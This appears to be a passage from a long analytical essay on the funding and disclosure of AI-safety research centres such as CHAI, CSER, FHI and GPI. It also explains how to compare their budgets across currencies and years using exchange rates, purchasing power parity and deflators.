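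The last review in the series gave CSER's expenditure for 2020 as $854,000, although the previous year's review had given £854,000 for 2019-20. The number is the same, so someone must have changed the currency sign without converting the amount, as an earlier review had done with FHI's award. The $1.3 million for 2021 comes from the same sentence and is probably in pounds too. If so, CSER spent 8% more than its revised budget. If the 2021 figure is in dollars, CSER spent only about £0.95 million, a fifth less than it had budgeted. The estimate of CSER's growth also depends on which currency is correct.

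CSER's underspending in 2019-20 looks different from CHAI's, because CSER seems to have postponed most of the spending and cancelled little of it. It spent £246,000 (22%) less than planned, partly because of the pandemic, and raised the next year's budget by £320,000. In late 2019 it had planned to spend £1.98 million over the two years. A year later, its spending for the first year and new budget for the second totalled £2.05 million, only 4% more. Postponement is to be expected when funders have promised fixed sums for particular projects, as CSER's had.

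### How much of CSER's money went to AI

The reviewer estimated in 2017 that a little under half of CSER's budget went to research on AI risk. If the share was 45%, that research received about £340,000 of the £750,000. The reviewer gave no method, and nobody can check the estimate against CSER's accounts without knowing which grants or staff the reviewer counted.

Publications give a second estimate of AI's share of spending. The review for 2019 lists eleven papers and reports led by CSER researchers. Three are about AI: one on ways of picturing its future, one on malicious uses and one on machine learning in nuclear weapons systems. The rest cover subjects such as climate diplomacy, animal feed and the ethics of extinction. If spending were split in the same proportion, AI would account for 27% of the £801,000 spent in 2018-19, or about £220,000, compared with £360,000 under the 45% estimate.

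The same method gives a much higher share for 2020. Six of the ten CSER publications in that year's review concern AI, and 60% of the £854,000 spent in 2019-20 would be about £510,000. Some of the rise may be real, since the three most prominent researchers to join CSER in 2020 all worked on AI. But the reviewer also changed what he listed, leaving out much of CSER's other work that year because he hadn't read it, so 60% is too high.

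A more basic problem is that a count of papers doesn't measure the work that went into them. If a philosopher writes two papers alone in a year while four people spend the same year on one report, the philosopher gets twice the weight of the whole team. Papers also appear months or years after a centre has paid for the work. Staff time would be a better basis, and CSER could easily calculate it from its payroll.

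Until it does, a range of roughly a quarter to a half of CSER's spending is a safer estimate for AI safety than any single percentage. For 2018-19, that is £200,000 to £400,000. Counting all of CSER's spending as AI safety spending would overstate its contribution two to four times, but excluding CSER because it is "not an AI institute" would omit a group about as large as many university laboratories.

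### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Cambridge's second centre in this field, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, studies only AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates its founding to 2015, the year the Leverhulme Trust announced a £10 million grant to the centre. Over ten years the grant averages £1 million a year, more than CSER spent in any year up to 2019-20.

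Cambridge shared this £10 million with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Russell's $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust was very likely Berkeley's part, because it was also spread over ten years. At the August 2016 rate of about $1.31 to the pound, it was worth £1.1 million, or 11% of the grant. That leaves £8.9 million for Cambridge, or £0.9 million a year, minus whatever went to Oxford and Imperial. Adding the full £10 million to Russell's grants would count Berkeley's part twice.

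The centre probably spent less than this average in its first year or two, while it was still hiring, and more later.

Not all of its research is about preventing harm from advanced AI. In 2020, for example, its researchers and CSER's co-wrote a paper on the ethics of using AI during the pandemic, mainly about issues such as privacy and fairness. A narrow total for AI safety would exclude that paper, while a broad one would include everything the centre does.

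The two Cambridge centres also worked closely together. Four of CSER's six AI publications in the 2020 review had co-authors from the Leverhulme Centre. Adding the two centres' expenditure counts no money twice, because each pound leaves only one account, but adding their publication lists would count the joint papers twice. Dividing CSER's spending by its number of AI papers would understate the cost of each paper, since the Leverhulme Centre paid some of the authors.

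### One large donor or many grants

CHAI relied on one donor for nearly all its recorded donations, so losing that donor would have been disastrous. But the donor gave it several years' money at once, for a broad purpose, and CHAI could cut its spending for two years without losing the rest of the money. CSER depended less on any one funder but had to keep replacing grants as they ended.

Runway describes CHAI's position reasonably well and CSER's badly, and the reviewer stopped calculating it for CSER. An invented example shows why. A centre has three projects that each cost £400,000 a year. The first grant has one year left, the second two and the third three, so the centre has £2.4 million and spends £1.2 million a year. Its runway is two years. But after one year a third of the staff lose their funding, and the centre can't use the third project's grant to keep them, because the funder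 gave it only for that project.

CSER's grants ended at different times between early 2021 and mid-2024, so it was probably in a similar position. A postdoctoral researcher there would have cared much more about when her own grant ended than about the centre's average.

Fixed grant terms also make a centre's research follow its funders' interests. CSER, which studies several kinds of risk, can move a grant for nuclear risk to AI only if the funder agrees. The share of its work on AI therefore changes mainly when old grants end and new ones begin, and a percentage from 2017 is a poor estimate of the share after 2020. CHAI doesn't have this problem because it works only on AI, though some of its work has little to do with the gravest risks.

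### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The reviews cover spending through 2021 and budgets for 2022. For later years, the best evidence is the scheduled end dates of the known grants.

CHAI's five-year renewal began in January 2021, so it would have ended around January 2026 unless the change in April 2024 also extended it. If CHAI spent $1.75 million a year from 2022 to 2025, it spent $8.25 million over the five years. Even if all of that came from the renewal, $3.7 million would be left, enough for about two more years at that rate. If spending grew to $3 million a year after 2022, the money would have run out by the end of the five years. CHAI could plausibly have spent anywhere between $1.75 million and $3 million in 2025.

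All the grants that CSER held in 2021 were due to end by mid-2024, so any spending in 2025 and 2026 must have come from later grants or extensions and can't be estimated from the old series. The Leverhulme Centre's ten-year grant ended in December 2025 if it ran from the announcement, or in 2026 or later if it ran from the centre's opening. The main long-term grants to the Leverhulme Centre and CHAI therefore came up for replacement at almost the same time.

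## What the institutes disclose about their money

CHAI's and CSER's spending is public mainly because one donor asked for the figures. He published a review of AI safety organisations under a pseudonym every year from 2016 to 2021 to help other donors decide where to give. No law required the organisations to answer him, and FHI gave him no spending figures from 2017 onwards.

### How the reviews worked

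The reviewer wanted to compare each organisation's research with its spending. He asked each one what it had spent, what it planned to spend in the next year, and how much it held in cash and pledges. He also read a selection of its recent papers, judged their value, and sent the organisation a draft of its section before publishing.

The comparison was informal. He listed joint papers under the first author's organisation, and he admitted understating CHAI's output because he covered only a sample of its papers. He doesn't mention checking anyone's figures against audited accounts.

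He used runway to judge how urgently an organisation needed donations. In 2018 he gave less weight to appeals from charities that wanted more than a year's spending in the bank, and he later raised this threshold to about eighteen months. He also changed how he calculated runway. In 2018 he divided an organisation's reserves by the part of next year's budget that no funder had yet committed to pay, and in later years by the whole budget. For example, if an institute has $3 million in reserve and a funder has committed to pay $500,000 of its $2 million budget, its runway is two years by the 2018 method and a year and a half by the later one. Runways from 2018 therefore look longer than later ones for the same finances.

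### FHI's answers

| Review | FHI's response | What the review says about its money |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Asked to be left out | Nothing |
| 2018 | Didn't reply to emails about donations | Only Open Philanthropy's award, in the wrong currency |
| 2019 | Didn't reply | Nothing |
| 2020 | Wrote after publication that it couldn't share figures but would welcome donations | Nothing |
| 2021 | Couldn't share figures, reportedly because the university had barred it from fundraising | A guess that the budget was fairly large, and word that the money would last until fundraising resumed |

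The freeze on FHI's fundraising can explain at most the last two rows, because it began in 2020, three years after FHI first asked to be left out. Even for 2021 the explanation is incomplete, because telling someone what an institute spent last year isn't fundraising. A cautious administrator might think otherwise, though, when the person asking writes a guide for donors.

A more likely reason for FHI's earlier silence is that it had little to gain from disclosing its finances. It was short of suitable people more than money, so small donations would have made little difference, and the donor behind its large 2018 award could ask for any figures it wanted.

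The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by one third that year, with larger research and operations teams. If spending grew at the same rate and reached the roughly £1 million a year that Open Philanthropy reported in early 2017, it would have been about £750,000 the year before. This is a rough guess, because new staff who arrive late in a year add little to that year's spending.

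### What the other institutes shared

CHAI was the most open of the university centres. It gave the reviewer detailed accounts in 2018, and in later years he published its spending, budget and reserves. The detailed accounts stayed private, which is one reason outsiders can't explain the $3 million gap in CHAI's reserves at the end of 2021.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the most useful comparison with FHI because it was also part of Oxford. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. GPI told the reviewer that it had spent £600,000 in 2018-19, £850,000 in 2019-20 and £1 million in 2020-21. It had planned to spend £1.4 million in each of the last two of those years, but spent 39% less in the first and 29% less in the second. An Oxford institute could evidently share such figures, at least when the university hadn't restricted its fundraising.

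GPI, however, did not report a runway, because it had to secure the full cost of every employee's contract several years ahead. Suppose an institute hires five researchers on three-year contracts at £60,000 a year each. It needs £900,000 on the first day, and all of it is committed to those contracts, so the institute can't afford a sixth researcher. But because it spends £300,000 a year, its runway is three years, and a donor who applied the eighteen-month rule would wrongly conclude that it had money to spare.

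The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private, but it told the reviewer that it had spent $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. FHI published its research but withheld its spending figures, so outsiders could not work out what research a donor's money paid for at either institute.

### Why university centres are harder to see

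The 2019 review covers seven university research organisations and gives yearly spending for three of them (CHAI, CSER and GPI). It gives only the founding awards for the centres at Georgetown ($55 million) and UCLA ($1.5 million), and no financial figures for FHI or the Leverhulme Centre. The reviewer may not have asked all seven for figures, since he assumed that the Georgetown centre had enough money. The review also gives spending figures for at least six independent non-profits.

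A charity is a legal person with its own bank account, financial year and trustees, who are responsible for its accounts. A university centre usually has none of these. Its staff work for the university, which holds the centre's money under a separate code for each grant, while a department may pay for the professor and the building. To find out what the centre spent, someone has to add up the spending under each code and decide which shared costs to include. The director may not have permission to publish the result.

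FHI's AI governance group left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation. That year's review reports that the group had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two to three years, which implies planned spending of roughly $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year. FHI, which remained part of Oxford, could not share any financial information for the same review.

### Where else to look

If an institute doesn't answer an outsider's questions, the outsider can look for its money in other records. Suppose an American foundation promises a British university £3 million over three years for an AI safety institute, and gives £300,000 to a separate charity that supports the institute. In the first year the foundation pays the university £1 million. The institute spends £600,000 of it, and the charity spends £100,000 on the institute's behalf.

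| Record | What an outsider would find for the first year |
|---|---|
| The foundation's grant database | Awards of £3m and £300,000, probably in dollars |
| The foundation's US tax return | Payments of £1m and £300,000, in dollars |
| The university's accounts | A total for all its research, perhaps several hundred million pounds |
| The supporting charity's accounts | Income of £300,000 and spending of £100,000 |
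| Public grant registers | Nothing |
| A freedom-of-information request to the university | Spending of £600,000, if the university releases it |

The institute's work cost £700,000 that year. Only someone who had both the charity's accounts and the answer to the request would know.

American non-profits file a public yearly tax return, Form 990. It lists income, spending, assets and the pay of senior staff, but the public copies of most charities' returns leave out donors' names. Private foundations file a different version that lists their grants. Public universities such as Berkeley generally don't have to file at all, and a private university files one return for the whole institution. The form is therefore more useful for studying the finances of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports CHAI from outside, than those of CHAI itself. Non-profits can also file it almost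 eleven months after their financial year ends.

In England and Wales, most charities send their accounts to the Charity Commission, the regulator, which puts them on a public register. Oxford and Cambridge are charities too, but the law exempts them from registering. They publish accounts for the whole university. An institute with £2 million of a £700 million research income would be 0.3% of the total, which could be lost to rounding in many tables.

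Donors' databases are the easiest place to start, and they supplied most of the award figures for FHI and CHAI. But donors decide what to list and when to revise it, and no database records when the institute spent the money. Public registers, such as the NSF's list of awards and UKRI's Gateway to Research, give the amount, dates and lead researcher of each government grant. They list almost nothing for an institute that relies on private donations. FHI's main public entry would be the European Research Council's award to Bostrom.

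Of these routes, only a freedom-of-information request can show what a university centre actually spent. British universities must normally answer within twenty working days, but they can refuse if finding the information would take more than eighteen hours of work, and they can withhold personal data and some confidential or commercial information. California has a similar law that covers Berkeley. Such laws don't cover private American universities or most charities.

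Oxford also has to supply only information it already holds. A request for its total spending on AI safety is likely to be refused, because no finance office keeps such a category. A better request would ask for the yearly income and spending on each of FHI's project codes from 2017-18 to 2023-24, without staff names. If Oxford still has the records, the answer could show how much of the 2018 award FHI left unspent.

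### The Future of Humanity Foundation's missing accounts

Accounts can go unseen even when there is a legal duty to publish them. The Future of Humanity Foundation, a separate charity set up partly to support FHI, registered in November 2020 with Bostrom as chair. The other trustees included Jaan Tallinn, a donor and co-founder of CSER, and Nick Beckstead, who had overseen grants at Open Philanthropy.

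The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* gives figures for only one year, the year to March 2022, when the foundation received £270,350 and spent £72,820, leaving £197,530 (73% of its income) unspent. The accounts for the next two years were due at the end of January 2024 and in January 2025, but the commission had received neither by late August 2025.

A third set of accounts fell due in January 2026, but in April the Charity Commission's *Financial history Future of Humanity Foundation* still showed only the 2022 figures. By late May the foundation's reporting was 850 days overdue, according to the Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation*.

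The foundation was also a company, so it had to file accounts with Companies House, the British company register, and it missed that deadline too. Companies House's *Company Overview for Future of Humanity Foundation (12534063)* shows that it also missed a 7 April 2024 deadline for another filing, and lists an active proposal to strike it off, which would dissolve the company.

Late accounts aren't evidence that anyone misused money, since the trustees of a small charity may neglect its paperwork once the institute it supported has closed. But the register doesn't show whether the £197,530 later went to FHI, went to another project or stayed in the bank. The missing years are also the most important for FHI's history, because they cover the end of the hiring freeze and the months before the closure.

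The Charity Commission can press a charity for its accounts, but the process is slow. Charity Times' *Funder that showed blatant disregard for its responsibilities removed from Charity Register* describes a grant-maker whose overdue accounts dated back to 2018. The Commission opened an investigation in 2020 and removed the charity after its trustees missed several deadlines and ignored an official warning. Financial Accountant's *Charity watchdog removes Future Vision Consortium from register* explains that the Commission also runs "double-defaulter" inquiries into charities that fail to submit accounts twice in five years. The Future of Humanity Foundation has fitted that description since early 2025, but removing it from the register would not give the public its accounts.

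### Arguments for and against disclosure

Donors have the most obvious interest in seeing accounts, because money can go missing even in well-run organisations. The reviewer mentioned a major theft from MIRI by a former employee in 2009. He thought belonging to a university might offer some protection, but he also cited Imperial College London, which misplaced $333,000 connected with a health programme it housed.

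A donor to a university centre also needs to know whether the university will cut its own funding in response. Suppose a university pays £200,000 a year towards a centre and a donor adds £100,000. If the university then cuts its contribution to £100,000, the centre has gained nothing and the donor has in effect paid for something else at the university. This would be easier to spot if the centre published its total spending every year.

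None of this strictly requires publication, since a donor can ask for figures in private. In 2021 the reviewer passed over some organisations because they disclosed too little to evaluate. He gave his own money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers among others. He considered its public disclosure weak that year, but it had told him enough privately.

Private disclosure works less well when the people who see the figures have ties to the people who spend the money, as many do in a small field. In 2016 the reviewer complained that Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI involved people who shared a house with its staff or were dating their colleagues. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest himself, some of which he couldn't reveal, that he told readers to assume he might be conflicted about every organisation. If the figures were published, readers could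 check at least part of an assessment without trusting its author.

Dependence on one donor makes the problem worse. In 2017 the reviewer called Beckstead probably the most important funder of AI safety work, through his roles at Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and argued that the field's health shouldn't depend on one person. If only the main donor sees an institute's accounts, other donors can't easily tell whether their money is needed, and a researcher considering a job there can't tell what would happen if that donor stopped giving.

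An institute with large reserves has a reason not to disclose them, because doing so may discourage donations. CHAI had six years of runway in 2021, which suggested that small donors should give elsewhere. CHAI deserves credit for sharing the figure anyway, but donors can't count on every institute to do the same.

Staff privacy is a better reason for withholding some details. If a centre with a director and two researchers publishes a payroll of £220,000, and its job adverts show that each researcher costs £50,000, anyone can work out that the director costs £120,000. Publishing a single total for pay and other spending solves most of this problem, which hardly arises in a centre of twenty people.

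Some donors also want to stay anonymous, for instance to avoid requests for money. An institute can protect their anonymity by publishing its total income without naming donors, as most American charities do in their public tax returns. This works less well if one anonymous donor provides most of the money, because readers can estimate that donor's contribution by subtracting the known grants from the total.

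University rules are harder to get around, since a director who ignores them may lose the university's support. But the university chose these rules, and its finance office could publish the figures itself.

In his first review, in 2016, the reviewer suggested that every organisation publish an annual table of its income and spending for the past three years, its projections for the next year and its number of employees. Such a table needs only about nine numbers and no donor names. Oxford could still publish one for FHI's last three years.

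## Converting budgets between currencies and years

Even if every institute published its accounts, the figures would be in different currencies and in the prices of different years. Anyone comparing Oxford with Berkeley, or Cambridge in 2017 with Cambridge in 2021, has to choose a conversion method, and each method measures something different.

### Exchange rates, purchasing power and inflation

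A market exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. A spot rate is that price on a given day, and a yearly average is the mean of the daily rates. The Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2022) gives yearly averages of $1.2768 to the pound for 2019, $1.2829 for 2020 and $1.3764 for 2021. Year-end rates can be quite different from these averages. *Currency Conversions*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database FRED, gives $1.3420 for the end of 2020 and $1.3434 for the end of 2021. The pound therefore rose by 7% from 2020 to 2021 when measured by yearly averages, and by 0.1% when measured by year-end rates.

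An institute pays salaries all year, so the year's average exchange rate suits its spending, while the spot rate on the day suits a single payment or a bank balance. For example, CHAI's reserves of about $11 million at the end of 2021 were worth £8.2 million at the year-end rate. Open Philanthropy recorded a cost of $2.00 million for its £1.62 million grant to FHI in March 2017. Converting that grant at the 2017 average of about $1.29 to the pound would give $2.09 million, which is 5% too high.

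Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a basket of goods and services costs the same in two countries. If a basket costs $100 in the United States and £69 in Britain, the PPP is £0.69 per dollar. Dividing the PPP by the market rate, also in pounds per dollar, gives the price level ratio, which shows how expensive Britain is compared with the United States. Our World in Data's *GDP price levels relative to the US* (2026) reproduces this definition from the World Bank.

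In 2021 Britain's PPP was 0.944 times the market exchange rate, according to FRED's *Price level of Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities*, which uses the Penn World Table, an academic dataset. This means British prices were about 6% below American ones. The market rate was £0.727 per dollar, so the PPP was £0.686. The series sets the American price level in 2021 at 1, so its values for other years also include American inflation and can't simply be multiplied by the market rate to get a PPP.

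A deflator is a price index used to convert sums from different years into the money of one base year. If the index was 100 in 2015 and 104 in 2017, £1 million spent in 2015 is equivalent to £1.04 million in 2017 pounds.

| Converter | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spot rate | Pounds × dollars per pound on the day | What did a payment cost the donor, or what was a balance worth? |
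| Average rate | Pounds × mean dollars per pound over the year | What did a year's spending cost in dollars? |
| PPP | Pounds ÷ pounds per dollar for the same basket | What would the same goods and services have cost in the United States? |
| Pay parity | Pounds of pay ÷ (British pay in pounds ÷ American pay in dollars for the same job) | How much staff time did the money buy? |
| Deflator | Sum × index in base year ÷ index in year of spending | How did purchasing power change over time? |

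National statisticians mostly use purchasing power parity (PPP) to compare research spending. The National Science Board's *Comparing International R&D Expenditures* (2018) explains that market exchange rates may misstate the cost of things that countries don't trade, and that speculation and political events also affect these rates. China's research spending in 2013 was $334 billion at PPP but $191 billion at market rates. For Britain and the United States, the two rates differed by only 6% in 2021.

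### CSER's figures for 2017, 2020 and 2021

The pseudonymous donor's reviews put CSER's budget at about £750,000 in 2017, and its expenditure at $854,000 in 2020 and $1.3 million in 2021. Someone who ignored the currency signs would see a rise of 14% from 2017 to 2020 and 52% from 2020 to 2021.

The second column below shows the figures as the reviews printed them, and the other three show them in pounds under different assumptions.

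| Year | As printed | Converted at yearly average | Converted at year-end rate | If the dollar signs are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (budget) | £750,000 | £750,000 | £750,000 | £750,000 |
| 2020 (expenditure) | $854,000 | £666,000 | £636,000 | £854,000 |
| 2021 (expenditure) | $1,300,000 | £944,000 | £968,000 | £1,300,000 |
| Change, 2017 to 2020 | – | −11% | −15% | +14% |
| Change, 2020 to 2021 | +52% | +42% | +52% | +52% |

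If each year's figure is converted at that year's average exchange rate, the rise from 2017 to 2020 becomes a fall of 11%, and growth in the last year drops from 52% to 42%. The pound was worth 7% more dollars in 2021 than in 2020, so part of the growth measured in dollars came from the exchange rate.

These results assume that CSER reported pounds and that the reviewer converted them at each year's average rate. He published in December, so he might instead have used the rate on that day. In that case the year-end column is the better estimate, and growth in the last year is again 52% because the two year-end rates were almost equal.

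The last column is the most likely to be right, since the reviewer probably changed the currency sign without converting the number. If so, converting it would wrongly make a centre that grew between 2017 and 2020 appear to have shrunk, and would understate CSER's 2021 spending by £356,000. Finding out which currency the original figure was in matters more here than the choice of exchange rate.

Part of the 14% rise comes from comparing a budget with expenditure. CSER spent £789,000 in 2017-18, and the rise from that figure to £854,000 is 8%.

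### Ranking three institutes

GPI at Oxford spent £1 million in the university year 2020-21. The table ranks it against CHAI and CSER using the average market exchange rate and the PPP rate for 2021. CSER appears twice because the currency of its figure is uncertain.

| Institute | Reported expenditure | At the market rate | At PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, if in pounds | £1.3m | $1.79m | $1.89m |
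| GPI | £1.0m | $1.38m | $1.46m |
| CSER, if in dollars | $1.3m | $1.30m | $1.38m |
| CHAI | $1.25m | $1.25m | $1.25m |

Converting at purchasing power parity (PPP) raises the budgets of both British institutes by 6% and leaves CHAI's unchanged. The ranking stays the same, but GPI's lead over CHAI grows from 10% to 17%. CSER ranks first if its figure is in pounds and second if it is in dollars.

GPI's £1 million would fall to CHAI's $1.25 million only at a conversion rate of £0.80 per dollar. At that rate, British costs would have to be 10% above American ones, but the general price level was 6% below. A break-even rate like this is often more useful than a converted figure, because a reader who distrusts the PPP can judge whether £0.80 is plausible.

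GPI's lead over CSER is much less certain if CSER's figure is in dollars. GPI's year ran from August 2020 to July 2021, so its spending should be converted at a rate between the 2020 and 2021 averages. The midpoint is $1.33 to the pound, which puts GPI's spending at $1.33 million, slightly more than CSER's $1.30 million. At the 2020 average, GPI's spending would be $1.28 million, less than CSER's. A gap of 2% or 3% is too small to support a ranking when the accounting years don't match.

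The exchange rate also affects the measured growth in GPI's spending. In pounds, spending rose by 18%, from £850,000 in 2019-20 to £1 million in 2020-21. In dollars, again using the mean of the average exchange rates for the two calendar years that each budget year spans, it rose by 22%, from $1.09 million to $1.33 million.

Confusing budgets with expenditure would distort the ranking more than choosing the wrong conversion rate. GPI had planned to spend £1.4 million in 2020-21, or $1.93 million at the market rate. That figure would put it first even if CSER's was in pounds. For the following year, GPI budgeted £1.8 million and CHAI $1.75 million. At the 2021 rate, GPI's budget was 42% larger than CHAI's, although its spending had been only 10% larger.

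### Sterling's fall after June 2016

The pound fell sharply after Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, from an average of about $1.53 in 2015 to about $1.29 in 2017. A list that converted budgets to dollars at these rates would show a cut of about 16% for an institute that spent £1 million each year, even if it had the same staff on the same pay.

When the pound fell against the dollar between 2015 and 2017, the effect on a British institute depended on the currency of its grants. A grant of $300,000 a year from an American donor would have been worth £196,000 in 2015 and £233,000 in 2017, and the difference would have paid for perhaps half a researcher. If the donor had promised £200,000 a year instead, the institute's income would have stayed the same and the donor's cost would have fallen from $306,000 to $258,000. Open Philanthropy likewise set the maximum for its 2018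 award to Oxford in pounds.

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute awarded Oxford and Cambridge a joint grant of $1.5 million, which Oxford announced as £1 million. At the average exchange rate for 2017, it was worth £1.16 million. Any part of the grant paid after the Brexit vote therefore funded more British research than the announcement implied, unless the universities had fixed the exchange rate in advance.

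The fall in the pound raised the sterling cost of anything priced in dollars. A $50,000 bill for rented computing rose from about £33,000 to £39,000. An institute that received mostly American donations and spent mostly on British salaries still gained overall. CSER and FHI both had American money in these years, but neither published enough detail to work out how much they gained.

### Inflation first or conversion first

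Comparing British spending in 2015 and 2017 in real dollars requires adjusting for inflation and converting the currency. The order changes the result, because adjusting first uses British inflation and the 2017 exchange rate, while converting first uses American inflation and the 2015 exchange rate.

Let *E* be the pounds an institute spent in 2015. Let *B* be the British price index, *A* the American one and *S* the number of dollars per pound, with 0 for 2015 and 1 for 2017. The two results, both in 2017 dollars, are:

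Inflation first: *X* = *E* × (*B*₁ ÷ *B*₀) × *S*₁

Conversion first: *Y* = *E* × *S*₀ × (*A*₁ ÷ *A*₀)

Dividing the second by the first cancels *E* and leaves:

*Y* ÷ *X* = (*S*₀ × *B*₀ ÷ *A*₀) ÷ (*S*₁ × *B*₁ ÷ *A*₁)

The expression *S* × *B* ÷ *A* is the real exchange rate, which tracks the price of British goods relative to American goods in the same currency. The two results therefore differ by the change in this rate. They agree only if the pound rises or falls just enough to offset the difference in inflation.

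Suppose an institute spent £1 million in 2015, and over the next two years prices rose by 4% in Britain and 3% in the United States. Adjusting for inflation first gives £1.04 million in 2017 pounds, which is $1.34 million at the 2017 rate of $1.29 to the pound. Converting first, at the 2015 rate of $1.53, gives $1.53 million in 2015 dollars, or $1.58 million in 2017 dollars. The second result is 17% higher because the pound's real exchange rate against the dollar was 17% higher in 2015, at 1.53 compared with 1.30 in 2017 (1.29 × 1.04 ÷ 1.03).

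Suppose the institute spent £1.04 million ($1.34 million) in 2017, just keeping up with British inflation. Its real spending is unchanged if we adjust for inflation before converting to dollars. Converting first makes it appear to fall by 15%, from $1.58 million to $1.34 million, even though the research is the same in both cases.

The order of adjusting for inflation and converting currencies can matter even when the exchange rate hasn't moved. Dougherty, Inklaar and colleagues (2007), in *International Comparisons of R&D Expenditure*, give a market rate of £0.61 per dollar for both 1987 and 1997. Over that decade the general PPP rose from £0.56 to £0.63 per dollar, so British prices rose about 12% more than American ones. If American prices rose by 30%, for example, British prices rose by about 46%. Spending of £1 million in 1987 would then be $2.39 million in 1997 dollars if adjusted for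 British inflation before conversion, and $2.13 million if converted first and then adjusted for American inflation, a difference of 11%. A change in PPP between two distant years is only a rough measure of relative inflation, because the basket of goods and services used to calculate PPP also changes.

To track how much research a British institute does, it is better to adjust for British inflation first and then convert every year's figure at one fixed rate. The growth rates will then be the same in dollars as in pounds. Converting first makes sense for an American donor who wants to know how much the institute's work cost over the years in dollars of constant purchasing power, since the donor paid at each year's exchange rate.

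### The OECD's advice

The standard guidance on both conversions is in an annex to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002), the handbook government statisticians use to measure research. The 2015 edition did not replace this annex, and the OECD's *Annexes to the Frascati Manual* still refers statisticians to the 2002 version because there is no newer one.

The manual recommends using the same method for inflation and currency as far as possible. In practice, this means adjusting for inflation with the GDP deflator, which covers the prices of everything a country produces, and converting currencies with the PPP for GDP. The order of these steps then matters less than it does with market rates, because PPP should move with the difference in inflation between two countries. If British prices rise 1% more than American ones, the PPP should also rise by about 1%, so the real exchange rate in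 the equation above stays roughly the same.

Statisticians revise purchasing power parities (PPPs) after new price surveys, and the revisions can be large. The OECD (2026) put China's research spending in 2024 at 102% of the American total with the latest PPP, at 90% to 95% with the PPP for 2020, and at about 50% with market exchange rates. When PPP figures for two countries come from different publications, part of the difference between them may come from the price surveys used.

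Trends also depend on the conversion method. From 2014 to 2024, the European Union's research spending fell from 70% to 60% of the American level at purchasing power parity (PPP), a relative decline of 14%, and from 57% to 43% at market exchange rates, a relative decline of 25%. The OECD prefers PPP for such comparisons because currency markets are volatile, but it warns that the available PPPs are designed for GDP rather than for research.

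The GDP deflator has a similar weakness. According to the *Frascati Manual*, the cost of research can be expected to rise faster than the deflator over the long run. As workers produce more per hour, wages can rise faster than the prices of what they make. Research groups spend heavily on staff, so their costs follow wages.

Suppose an institute's spending rises from £1 million to £1.3 million over ten years, while general prices rise by 25% and researchers' pay by 40%. Adjusted by the GDP deflator, its spending has grown by 4%. But if it spends everything on pay, it can now employ 7% fewer researchers. For an institute that spends most of its budget on pay, a pay index is a better guide than the GDP deflator to how much research it can fund.

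The manual warns against relying on official salary scales for pay indices, because employers may promote staff to higher grades for the same work, and the scales leave out pensions and other benefits. Average cost per employee includes these but also changes with the mix of staff. An institute that replaces two senior researchers with four postdocs would have a lower average cost even if nobody's pay had fallen.

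### PPPs for research

The general PPP includes food, haircuts and housing, few of which an institute buys. Dougherty and colleagues calculated separate PPPs for research in six rich countries, using survey data from 19 manufacturing industries and more than 35 interviews with research executives. They divided research costs into pay, materials, overhead and capital spending, and pay averaged about half of the total.

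British research in 1997 was about 11% cheaper than American research by their measure, while the general PPP made Britain 3% dearer:

| Cost in British manufacturing research, 1997 | Price level (United States = 100) |
|---|---|
| Pay of research staff | 58.9 |
| Materials and supplies | 149.3 |
| Other running costs | 107.1 |
| Capital spending | 105.2 |
| All research costs | 88.8 |
| Whole economy, by the general PPP | 103.2 |

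Research pay was much lower in Britain, but much higher materials costs offset a large part of the difference. A philosophy or AI safety institute buys few materials, so the difference in its costs should be closer to the difference in pay than a manufacturer's is.

For a rough estimate, suppose an institute in each country spends three-quarters of its money on pay and the rest on things whose prices follow the general PPP. Weighted by American spending, the average British price level is 0.75 × 58.9 + 0.25 × 103.2, or 70. To weight by British spending, we divide each share by its price level, add the results and invert the total, which gives 66. Dougherty and colleagues take the geometric mean of two such averages, which here is 68. At that price level, £1 million would have bought about 50% more in 1997 than the general PPP suggests.

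If the same ratio had held in 2021, GPI's £1 million would have matched about $2 million of spending in Berkeley, compared with $1.46 million at the general PPP. But it may not have held, since the pay figures are almost thirty years old and come from manufacturers. The method also assumes that research staff in all six countries are equally productive, so if American firms paid more because their researchers were more skilled, part of the apparent British advantage was a difference in quality. Universities competing with AI companies for researchers may also have to pay closer to an international salary than manufacturers did in 1997.

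Still, the study gives a good reason to distrust the general PPP for an institute with high staff costs. The general PPP differed from the research PPP by an average of 12 points across the five countries compared with the United States, and by 21 points for Japan. Dougherty and colleagues found that a simpler measure, which uses research pay for staff costs and the general PPP for everything else, came within about 7 points of their full calculation in every country. An analyst of AI safety budgets could make a similar estimate from the published pay scales of Oxford and Berkeley. The National Science Board described the question of what to do about research PPPs as unresolved.

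### Local prices in Oxford and Berkeley

National PPPs average prices over a whole country, but Oxford and Berkeley are both expensive places to live. The National Science Board raises a similar problem for developing countries, where research clusters in advanced cities that are more expensive than the rest of the country.

The objection matters only if one city is further above its national average than the other:

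Local PPP = national PPP × (Oxford prices ÷ British average) ÷ (Berkeley prices ÷ American average)

If prices in Oxford and Berkeley are both 20% above their national averages, the premiums cancel and the national PPP is correct. If Oxford is 15% above its national average and Berkeley 30%, the local PPP for 2021 falls from £0.686 to £0.607 per dollar, and GPI's spending rises from $1.46 million to $1.65 million. Oxford's premium would have to exceed Berkeley's by about 17% to bring GPI down to CHAI's level. If the San Francisco Bay Area has the larger premium, the national PPP understates GPI's lead.

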